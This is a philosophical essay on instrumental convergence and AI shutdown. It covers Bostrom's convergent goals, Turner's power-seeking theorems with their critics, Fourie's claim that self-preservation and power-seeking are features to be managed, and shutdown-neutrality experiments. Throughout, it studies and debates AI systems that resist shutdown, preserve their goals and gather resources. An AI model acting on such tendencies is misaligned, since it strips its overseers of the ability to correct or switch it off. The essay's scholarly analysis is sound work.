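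Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting each digit right, it will get about 3 per cent of the sums right. At 80 per cent per digit it will get 33 per cent right, and at 95 per cent it will get 77 per cent right. The model has improved steadily, but the graph of its scores shows a sudden rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made ordinary image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

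Wei replied that people often care about the whole answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Later experiments suggest that scoring explains much of the effect but not all of it. In 2024 a group at Tsinghua University compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even under smoother scoring. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, some runs learned the skill and others didn't, and the chance of success changed gradually with size. So a sudden improvement can be real in a single model even if the average over many models changes smoothly.

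This dispute is about whether people can predict that an ability will appear, which is a separate question from where the ability comes from. Nobody programmed GPT-3 to add, but its training text contains sums, and a model that adds correctly will predict them better. In Sober's terms, there was probably selection for adding, just as there was for the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit.

### What does the trainer intend?

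A joiner who draws up a plan for a drawer intends both the drawer and its parts, while a trainer chooses a training objective and some data and hopes that a certain behaviour will result.

A trainer mainly aims at the finished behaviour, and the objective and the data are her means of getting it. If she intended only the objective, the CoinRun agent would have been a success, because it reliably earned its reward in training. But anyone who wanted a coin collector would count it as a failure. We can't determine her intention from the data either. The designers of CoinRun put the coin at the far right of every level, presumably without wanting players to learn to run past coins.

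A trainer may intend an artifact's behaviour only in general terms. Thompson deliberately left the search free to use any physical property of the silicon, without having a particular one in mind. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classifies AI systems by the technical capability that people design them to have, such as predicting credit risk. He regards retraining, which changes the weights, as part of the nature of these artifacts. On his account, two systems with different weights can count as the same system if they have the same capability and meet the same standards of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. This fits how trainers work, since they rarely care which weights they get. It also means that their intentions leave much open, and the search may settle it in ways nobody would have chosen.

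A trained system's behaviour can differ from what the trainer wanted because the objective was wrong or because the system learned something other than the objective. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the system still scores well on its reward when it behaves badly. If it does, the reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent scored badly in the new levels, so the reward was not at fault. Hallucination is closer to a case of a faulty objective. A base model that guesses at birthdays does well at predicting text, and a model that guesses in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers does well in the exam, but the people who use these models wanted the truth.

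### Do the parts of a trained system have functions?

Thompson's computer copied settings from one generation to the next and favoured the ones that scored well. Millikan's theory bases direct proper functions on this kind of copying, so under it the unconnected cells could have the function of influencing their neighbours, even though Thompson discovered that influence only afterwards.

Training a neural network usually means adjusting a single set of weights many times, without making copies. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a broader theory of function, on which a thing can also have a function because it lasted when others like it did not, as when connections in the brain survive because they are useful. His theory might cover the parts of a neural network too, because training strengthens some connections and weakens others according to their effect on the objective. But he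 requires the things to compete in some way, and it is not obvious that weights do.

Even if parts of the CoinRun agent have functions, it is hard to say what they are. Suppose one part of the network makes the agent run right, and training preserved it because running right led to the coin. If its function is to run right, it works perfectly in the new levels, but if its function is to reach the coin, it fails in many of them. The training history doesn't favour either answer, because running right and reaching the coin almost always happened together. Millikan's derived functions would give an answer for the agent as a whole, since its trainers meant it to collect coins. But an engineer who wants to know what that part of the network does would still have to move the coin and observe how the agent behaves.

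## Does almost any goal give an AI system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources?

The CoinRun agent ran to the right because of where the coins lay in its training levels. Some researchers expect other tendencies to appear whatever goal a system has learned. A system that is switched off can't collect coins, cure diseases or calculate the digits of pi. So an intelligent system with any of these goals would seem to have a reason to stay on, even if nobody intended that.

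### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, develops the idea but thinks "drive" sounds too much like an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns, though hardly anyone has a drive to do so. They do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. Philosophers call this an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal, unlike a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake.

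Bostrom's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant system could care only about counting grains of sand. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
2. Some things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise such things and pursue them.
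4. So many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same few things, whatever their final goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis consists of the second premise and the conclusion. Bostrom names five things that agents would converge on, and gives exceptions to most of them:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal. This applies only if the goal extends into the future.
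- Keeping its final goals: an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. But it might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.
- Better reasoning: this helps with most tasks, but not always enough to be worth the trouble. A sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its brain.
- Better technology: an agent can do more with the same materials, if the improvement repays the cost of developing it.
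- Resources: matter and energy are useful for nearly everything, though competitors may already have taken them.

Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely they are. Once it has made the paperclips, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but Bostrom thinks the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and lost nothing by using the resources. The last condition matters because the agent would soon stop checking if it put even a small value on leaving electricity for other people.

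Bostrom concludes that a system with a goal as harmless as calculating pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself. This could bring it into conflict with people, who use those resources and can switch it off.

### A theorem about reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument in mathematical form. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard way to model a series of choices. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in the current one. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A discount rate, γ, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, the agent considers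 only the next state. When it is close to 1, the agent gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed and vary the rewards. They take a reward function and reshuffle its values among the states in every possible way. One action "tends" to be optimal over another if, for every starting reward function, it is optimal under at least as many of the reshuffled versions as the other is.

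The proof depends on symmetry. Suppose that going right offers a copy of everything that going left offers, plus something more. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right better. This pairing means that the functions that make left better can never outnumber those that make right better, and the additional options can make right better under still more functions.

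Shutdown is often a state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over the long run and could end up in several other states it can't leave, it does better by avoiding shutdown under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among states. In their Pac-Man example, the maze and ghosts stay the same but other reward functions replace the scoring. Under most of them, the player still does better by not getting caught straight away.

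### Three outcomes against one

A small example shows where the numbers come from. A system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose one of three other permanent outcomes. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and only long-run reward counts.

Two draws from a continuous distribution have no chance of being exactly equal, so one of the four outcomes is the best. Nothing distinguishes them before the draw, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of them require staying on, so the probability that the best outcome requires staying on is 3/4. If staying on leads to n outcomes, the probability is n/(n + 1).

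Reshuffling the rewards among the outcomes gives the same answer. Suppose there are four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10. The rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the system does best by staying on.

Turner and colleagues also define the power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

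Here V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, after discounting, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The average is over reward functions. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the system has power 1/2 when it is off, the average of a single draw, and 3/4 when it is on, the average of the highest of three draws.

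Gaining more power is not always the best plan. Suppose a short road leads to two towns, and a longer road leads to those two and one more. The longer road gives a traveller more power, 3/4 against 2/3 on the same scale. But anyone who prefers one of the first two towns should take the short road, so the longer road is better only a third of the time. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has an example with these numbers.

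The figure of 3/4 for staying on depends on several assumptions, which one can change one at a time:

| Change to the case | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| Staying on leads to nine outcomes | 9/10 |
| Only the next moment counts, and being on for that moment has its own reward from the same distribution | 1/2 |
| The three outcomes always have the same reward as each other | 1/2 |
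| Rewards are spread evenly, and staying on costs a quarter of their range | About 1/2 |
| Shutdown leads to twelve outcomes, each with its own reward | 1/5 |
| Designers give shutdown a higher reward than anything else | 0 |

These changes alter how far ahead the system looks, what it values and what its surroundings allow, without making it less intelligent. The 3/4 is a share of possible reward functions, and it would be a forecast about a real system only if that system's goal came from something like a random draw.

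Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in processes with finitely many states, that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and that some reshufflings may be more likely than others in practice. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, and conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they have not proved this, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

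### Desires drawn at random

Even if resources would help nearly every agent, it does not follow that nearly every agent will pursue them, because the pursuit may not be worthwhile. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things.

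One reply is that a superintelligent agent could get resources at very low cost. Bostrom imagines a space probe that builds copies of itself, so that an agent could gradually colonise much of the universe by launching just one. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only half right. If an agent finds a way to do a job with less energy, it has more energy left for whatever it wants, and we can know this without knowing what it wants. But an agent may also object to the job itself, and using less energy won't remove that objection.

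Gallow then tests the conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every way the world could turn out a number for how much she desires it. The numbers are random and independent of one another. Their average is the same for every world, and each number is as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount. If Sia has only two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

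Biases appear only in more complicated decisions, and Gallow finds three. One is that, when there are more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, provided her desires follow a normal distribution. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling. A certain result can be very good or very bad, and the best of many options is usually an extreme one. This bias gives little support to the goals on Bostrom's list. It may even count against self-improvement, because an agent that makes itself cleverer can't easily predict what it will do afterwards.

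Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will have to choose between two prizes tomorrow, and could change her desires today so that she would be certain to pick the first. She can keep her desires and get whichever prize she now likes better, or change them and get the first. That makes three possible results, because getting the first prize with her desires changed is a different result from getting it with them intact. If the three have independent rewards from the same distribution, changing her desires gives the best result only a third of the time, so she keeps them two times out of three.

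Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge this item on the list in a different way in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. An agent acts irrationally if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, they argue, so dropping it is not a failure of that kind. A reader replying to the paper on the forum LessWrong thought that people will probably build AI systems that judge the whole future by their present values. The timing problem seems to matter little for such a system, because it still has its goal while deciding whether to change it, and can see that the change would work against that goal. The argument does show that rationality alone doesn't make an agent judge the future by its present values.

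The third bias Gallow identifies is towards choices that lead to more choices. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes she has four plans, and three of them begin by waiting. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits with probability 3/4, the same probability that the system in the small case stays on.

But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Gallow offers Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she gets the same offer again. With a limit of three rounds, three of her four plans begin with the revolver. If she is equally likely to favour any of them, the reasoning that favoured waiting for a better prize now favours pulling the trigger. However, playing also leaves more to chance, and the first bias is against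 that. In an online discussion of a draft, a reader asked about a game in which gaining power early would pay off later, and Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Where Sia does have a bias, it may be small. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

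Bostrom's supporters could object that nobody expects an AI system's goals to look like Sia's. Her random desires cover her own actions as well as their results, so she may dislike the act of seizing a power station as easily as she may want the electricity. The goals in Bostrom's examples are all about results, and resources help more with those. Gallow thinks it would be wrong to rule out desires about actions, since an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to fight humanity. He also accepts that training a system for a task probably makes a desire to do that task more likely than other desires, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. So he has shown that we can't infer most of the tendencies on Bostrom's list from an agent's rationality if we know nothing about its desires. Trained systems could still have these tendencies because of the goals they learn.

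### Helpful compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin examines the claim that gathering resources helps with almost any goal. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of the agent's goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to open your umbrella, provided it isn't full of holes. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent could have.

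On a natural definition, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. An obvious baseline is the probability of success if the agent does nothing, but Sharadin gives a counterexample. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it only by doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore the only way for Artie to promote the goal, but the definition doesn't count it as promoting the goal, because it can't make success more likely than the baseline of doing nothing.

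Comparing an action with not doing it also fails. Suppose Artie would get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but it doesn't make him more likely to get it than not writing to the head, because he would get it either way.

Sharadin's solution is to treat every such claim as a comparison between two actions. Doing X instead of Y promotes a goal if success is more likely given X than given Y. He argues that Bostrom's premise then loses its support, and that rival accounts that explain promotion by how well an action fits a goal don't restore that support.

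Whether gathering resources promotes an agent's goal can depend on what else the agent could do. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Buying a dairy might eventually get you the milk if she would otherwise sit still, but it would only delay the milk if she would otherwise walk to the shop.

Bostrom's defenders can accept this and still say that for many long and open-ended goals, gathering resources first works better than starting straight away, as when a company raises money before building a factory. But that claim is about particular goals and circumstances, and needs evidence about them. Sharadin also thinks that any such reasons are probably very weak.

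### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many will pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad notes that money helps with many of his own goals and that he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He thinks arguments for catastrophe need the third claim but usually support only the first.

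He criticised the theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and in 2026 raised three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as evidence of catastrophe. One is that a tendency to resist shutdown doesn't show that a system is trying to take control of the world, even though a system that was trying to would presumably resist shutdown. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent could want it in order to save the whales, for example.

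Another objection is that the threat looks too easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then engineers could make such agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad replies that, in that case, counting states was never a good way to predict what an agent will do.

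Defenders can reply that if a goal is about the outside world, every room in Dreamland is equally good, because the agent can't affect the world from any of them. The outcomes of staying on may differ greatly in value, because in some of them the disease gets cured. So for goals of this kind it is reasonable to count shutdown as one outcome and staying on as many. This answer works, but it relies on knowing something about the goal, which the theorem had seemed to make unnecessary.

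Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting reshuffled rewards doesn't by itself show how a system is likely to behave. Suppose a system gives shutdown a reward of 10 and the other outcomes 1, 2 and 3. It would do better to stay on in 18 of the 24 reshufflings, but with its actual rewards it shuts down. The 18 matter only if the system could easily have had one of those other sets of rewards. Thorstad compares this with meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of reshuffling his values over these options would make him a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion, but it would not make him any more dangerous. Neither his upbringing nor a system's training sets values by reshuffling them.

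Later theorems partly answer these objections. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the original result to many kinds of non-optimal decision-making. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit the rewards a system received in training. They assumed that the system ends up with one of these goals at random, and proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to how trained systems acquire goals, since the CoinRun agent's training rewards also fit more than one goal. But the proof still assumes that the goal is chosen at random, and training may favour some goals over others.

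Thorstad expects mistaken goals to become less common as systems learn from more varied data, and points out that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and its answer was no. That is weak evidence of how it would act, because a system can describe the right action without taking it.

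His objections are strongest against the claim about catastrophe. A much smaller tendency would still be an unintended effect. A system that put off its own shutdown for ten minutes to finish a report would not threaten humanity, but its designers probably would not have wanted the delay.

### What comes with having a goal

An agent that chooses its actions by their expected effect on a goal will use whatever means it expects to help that goal on balance. That much follows from being goal-directed. A system with only a habit, as the CoinRun agent may have had, doesn't even choose means in this way.

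Self-preservation requires more, because the goal has to extend past the time of the shutdown and the system has to be able to recognize that shutdown would interfere with it. Many useful goals would meet these conditions. If a particular system is to finish a long job, it has to keep running until the job is done, which is an example of Aristotle's hypothetical necessity. But the goal may only require that somebody finishes the job. A system whose goal is for a disease to be cured might do best to let a better system replace it, and one that gave enough weight to its operators' decisions would have a reason to shut down when they asked.

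The tendency to gather resources depends even more on details such as whether the goal can be completed, whether other people own the resources, and how averse the system is to taking them.

Omohundro's definition allows for these tendencies to be counteracted, but the argument doesn't settle how hard that is. In the small case, a designer only has to assign a high value to shutdown. Engineers who train a system can reward it for shutting down, but it may learn something other than what they rewarded, as the CoinRun agent did.

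If you send a robot out for a quart of milk, it has a reason not to let anyone switch it off on the way home, but almost no reason to acquire anything except the milk. If you tell it instead to keep the house supplied with milk for the next thirty years, it has a reason to last that long, unless it expects you to replace it with a robot that is just as good. It might also have a reason to acquire resources that would help it supply the milk, such as a cow.

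## Are such tendencies features of an AI system or faults in it?

Suppose the milk robot buys a cow. Its owner might think it is faulty and call the repair shop, or might decide that this is what happens when you tell a capable machine to secure thirty years of milk. Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, argues for something like the second view and bases the argument on Aristotle.

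### Fourie's argument from constitution

Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want, usually treats instrumental goals as a source of risk. It tries to limit their symptoms, such as gathering resources. In the version of October 2025, Fourie proposes an alternative, which goes roughly like this:

1. An advanced AI system is an artifact with a formal and a material constitution.
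2. This constitution has effects that differ from what the designers intended.
3. Self-preservation and power-seeking are effects of this kind. They are per se outcomes of what the system is, not accidental malfunctions.
4. So people should put less effort into eliminating these tendencies and more into understanding, managing and directing them.

On this view, the tendencies are accidental only relative to the designers' aims, like the heat a refrigerator gives off.

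The last step doesn't follow from the one before it. The danger from old refrigerator latches was also a per se outcome of how the latches worked, but manufacturers eliminated it. Fourie could answer that planning differs from a latch because an agent that can't work out which means serve its goal is useless for long jobs, so people may be unable to do without the ability behind these tendencies. That is a good answer, but it adds a premise about what would be lost by removing the tendencies, which calling them per se outcomes doesn't establish.

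### The same chips can run a calculator

An AI system's hardware explains rather little about such tendencies. The chips in a data centre use electricity and get hot whatever they compute. The same chips could run a calculator program, which would not resist being closed.

Silicon makes it possible for a system to resist shutdown, but doesn't explain why one program would and another wouldn't. The material does matter in some ways, since planning takes a lot of computation and a system that runs on electricity stops without it. Thompson's evolved circuit also depended on the quirks of its silicon. But ordinary digital chips don't work that way, so engineers can move a model's weights to another make of chip and get nearly the same behaviour.

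So the argument has to rest on the formal constitution, not on the architecture alone. Engineers could train the same architecture to translate weather reports or to run a company's purchasing for ten years, and stockpiling would be of much use only for the purchasing. Huismann finds in Aristotle the standard that a cause must be neither too general nor too specific. "Advanced AI system" is too general by that standard, and "system that plans towards a goal lasting beyond today" comes closer to meeting it. Fourie's argument still holds with this correction, but only for systems of that kind, so applying it to a given AI system requires checking whether that system is one.

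### The revised argument

In a revised version of the paper, Fourie limits per se causation to the physical material. Silicon conducts electricity and transistors switch because of what they are. The system's behavior as an AI follows from ends that people impose on it when they design, train and deploy it.

The revision connects those ends to the unwanted tendencies through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. Wood and joints have nothing to do with sleep, but a bed has to be stable, roughly level and a suitable height. Similarly, an AI system that has to pursue an end for a long time in a certain environment may need things that nobody mentioned. If training rewards planning far ahead, and a company then uses the system where computing time is scarce, the system could need to gather computing time even though neither the trainers nor the company asked for that.

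Fourie also allows that such tendencies can arise by accident. Training data, a user's request and some limit in the infrastructure can combine to produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal, even though the system's end didn't require it. This resembles Aristotle's example of the man who met his debtor by chance. Fourie counts tendencies that arise either way as features, and again recommends managing them.

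The revision can explain why the calculator differs from the agent, since people give the two programs different ends, but it may concede too much. Learned weights could be the per se cause of an agent's behaviour even though the chips could have held other weights, just as a saw's teeth can be the per se cause of sawdust. Fourie's best defence is probably the chapter about the bed, where Aristotle says that artifacts have no inner source of change except the one in their materials.

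The two versions differ on whether the tendencies are per se outcomes, but their advice is nearly the same. This suggests that the advice depends less on Aristotle's kinds of cause than on how hard the tendencies are to remove.

### Is a useful means a required one?

Cooper (1987), in a chapter called *Hypothetical necessity and natural teleology*, explains that hypothetical necessity always concerns the means to a goal. If New York is north of New Brunswick and New Brunswick is north of Princeton, then New York must be north of Princeton, but this isn't hypothetical necessity because no goal is involved. The means must also be indispensable, and must be needed in addition to the goal rather than be part of it. Aristotle's example, in *On the Parts of Animals*, is food, which an animal cannot do without.

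In his convergence argument, Bostrom claims only that survival and resources would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. This doesn't show that those goals require them. For example, extra computing time may help an agent write a better report even if the agent could write the report without it.

Alternatives weaken the necessity further. In Cooper's account, a saw can be made of bronze or iron, so neither metal is necessary by itself. An AI system's survival is likewise necessary only if no copy or successor could finish its job.

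Fourie could reply that an end includes a standard for how well it must be achieved. Almost any saw will get through one plank, but a saw that has to cut all day needs good steel. Training often rewards the highest possible score. If the end is to do as well as possible, then any means that improves the result at all is necessary and not just useful. This seems to be the best way to save the argument, but it limits the argument to systems that maximise something.

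*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions convergence scenarios because they tend to involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas living things have competing values that keep one another in check. Language models learn from texts that express many different human goals, and if you ask one about climate change, it will typically list several strategies rather than a single optimal one. Such an answer is weak evidence about agents, because it doesn't show what the same model would do if given one task and the tools to carry it out.

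Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point that doesn't depend on how models write. Even an agent that maximises may have many goals, and something that helps with one can harm another. If the robot must supply milk and obey its owner, ignoring the off switch would help with the first goal but defeat the second. To show that self-preservation is necessary for a system, one has to consider all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

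Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs further support, because a catastrophe would itself defeat many goals. For example, a robot whose goal is to bring its owner milk cannot do so if the owner is dead.

### Whose end is it?

On Fourie's revised account, an AI system needs electricity for the sake of something people want, whereas an animal needs food for the sake of its own life. The revision relies on this contrast between artifacts and natural things. A horse can't develop into a cow, because its form governs how it grows, but people can put an artifact to a new use because its unity comes from outside and is fairly weak.

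This contrast still applies to autonomous AI systems, even though they act without anyone directing each step. Aristotle's mechanical puppets also moved by themselves, and they were still artifacts. Having well-organised parts doesn't remove the contrast either. Ferrario notes that philosophers traditionally gave artifacts a lower standing than natural beings, but also describes an account that brings the two closer together. It identifies an artifact by its function, its normal configuration and its "operational principle", the rules by which its parts work together to achieve its purpose. Organs contribute to the working of an animal in a similar way, but the comparison fits a jet engine as well as it fits a language model.

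Training makes the contrast harder to maintain. If a more capable version of the CoinRun agent gathered whatever it needed to keep running to the right, those things would be necessary for an end that nobody had chosen. Fourie could say that the training imposed this end unintentionally, as a dented mould puts a bump on every jelly. That seems reasonable, but then an engineer can't use the end she meant to give the system to work out what it will need, and has to find out what it learned.

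A system that repaired and retrained itself and worked mainly to keep itself going would be even harder to classify. Its need for electricity would be more like an animal's need for food, and it would make less sense to explain that need by a task someone had given it.

### What would removal cost?

A hypothetical necessity holds only while its condition does. In Fourie's revision, it depends on the end, the length of time and the environment, and developers can change all three. Fourie even suggests shortening the period over which systems plan, so that they have less need of resources or of their own survival. For example, a robot that gets milk doesn't need a cow if it plans only for today's shopping. An engineer who limits the robot in this way has eliminated the tendency from it, even if Fourie would call this managing the tendency.

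Fourie can fairly reply that some jobs are long. The purchasing system has to think about next year, so shortening its horizon makes it worse at its job. How much worse depends on the method. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to make agents indifferent to how long they would run while still making them good at their task. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues scored them on two measures:

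Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) × C(l)/C\*(l)

Here p(l) is the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a game of length l. C(l) is the average number of coins it collects in games of that length, and C\*(l) is the most any agent could expect to collect in that time. Neutrality is highest when every possible length is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

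Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still achieve less. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and has time to collect both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short game leaves time for one coin, the neutral agent collects an average of 1.5 coins, compared with two for the ordinary agent.

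| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delays shutdown | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Delays shutdown half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both agents have perfect usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. But the neutral agent collects fewer coins overall, and the gap widens as the long game offers more. With 99 coins in the long game, the neutral agent would average 50. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax. He says Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

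Losing half the coins is a small sacrifice if the agent would otherwise have fought its operators, but not if it would have shut down anyway. The result shows that a simple trained agent can be indifferent to shutdown. So a system can pursue a goal without tending to stay on, though removing that tendency may make it perform worse.

Asking an AI agent to shut down may be an easier way to get it to comply. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent does. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request also gives an agent evidence that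 carrying on could end badly.

An agent that responded like the dog could value staying on in general and still stop when somebody wanted it to. It would lose little performance, since it would give up its work only after a request. This depends on the agent caring about what people want. Thornley also thinks an aversion to tampering with the button would be difficult to train. Thorstad answers that an agent could heed an urgent warning even if it fell well short of doing everything people want.

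### When accidents count as features

Fourie's appeal to accident also makes it hard to see what would count as a fault, because a tendency would then be a feature both when the system's purpose requires it and when it arises by coincidence.

The best reply is that Fourie is talking about accidents as a class. Nobody can foresee every way training, users and equipment might interact, so a complex system will have some surprises. Every large computer program also has bugs, but programmers don't call a particular bug a feature just because some bugs are inevitable. Similarly, Perrow thought accidents were normal in plants like Three Mile Island, but the broken relief valve there was still a fault.

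Fixing each accident after it happens still won't prevent the next one. That is a reason to limit how much damage a system can do, whether or not we call its accidents features.

### The case for calling them faults

On the opposing view, an AI system that resists shutdown has a fault in its objective or in what it learned, which its developers should correct.

Whether this conflicts with Fourie's view depends on what a fault is. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artifact dysfunctions if it doesn't do what it is supposed to, like a screwdriver whose tip fits no screw. It misfunctions if it can do what it is supposed to but also, at least sometimes, has unintended and undesirable effects. By this definition, a robot that fetches the milk and then hides its off switch is misfunctioning. The old refrigerators misfunctioned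 too, although their latches held the door shut as intended. An effect can therefore follow from what an artifact is and still be a malfunction.

Floridi and colleagues are more reluctant to say that software malfunctions. They argue that a program, considered as a type rather than a particular copy, can't dysfunction and can misfunction only in a limited sense. Suppose a program for calculating factorials adds where it should multiply. It does the addition correctly, so it is carrying out its design, and the error lies in the design. On this view, whenever software goes wrong, a designer has made a mistake that needs correcting.

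de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, question an argument of this type. They say that it presupposes what they call "complete control" by the people who create software, and that it gives software engineers more extensive responsibilities than other makers have. Complete control is an especially doubtful assumption for trained systems, whose engineers don't choose the weights. There may be no line of code that corresponds to adding where one should multiply. The engineers did choose the training objective and the data, though, and they can change both.

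*Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that models most likely picked up the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. If so, the tendency would come from the choice of training texts rather than from the model having a goal, and developers could train it away with different examples, using the same kind of fine-tuning they already use for other purposes.

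Both explanations could be true of the same system. A model might imitate frightened people and also be able to work out that it can't finish a job after shutdown. Removing the imitation would leave that reasoning in place. *Existential Indifference* allows for this. It also proposes a constraint that would stop a system from treating its own existence as something it can change when it reasons about how to reach its goals. A system with this constraint might have trouble with ordinary maintenance, since it would presumably need to consider its own existence to know when to make a backup.

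Correction also requires the system to apply what it learns to new situations. Thorstad thinks current models do this fairly well. He says a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. Similarly, a model that learns to respect some shutdown requests might respect other requests too, though this is more plausible when they resemble the ones in training.

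In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about whether people will manage to align very powerful AI systems. They expect such systems to form goals that conflict with human ones, and they call the track record of alignment techniques "uninspiring". These doubts count against relying on correction, but they also give little support to management, because directing a very powerful system with conflicting goals could be at least as hard as training it not to have them.

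### Advice for developers and regulators

Someone who regards these tendencies as faults will tell developers to find the cause in the objective or the data, retrain the system and test it again under new conditions. Thorstad doubts that the problem is as difficult as many people think, but still welcomes proposals to include more shutdown requests in training. A regulator who saw the tendencies as faults could treat resistance to shutdown as a product defect and require developers to show before release that they had corrected it.

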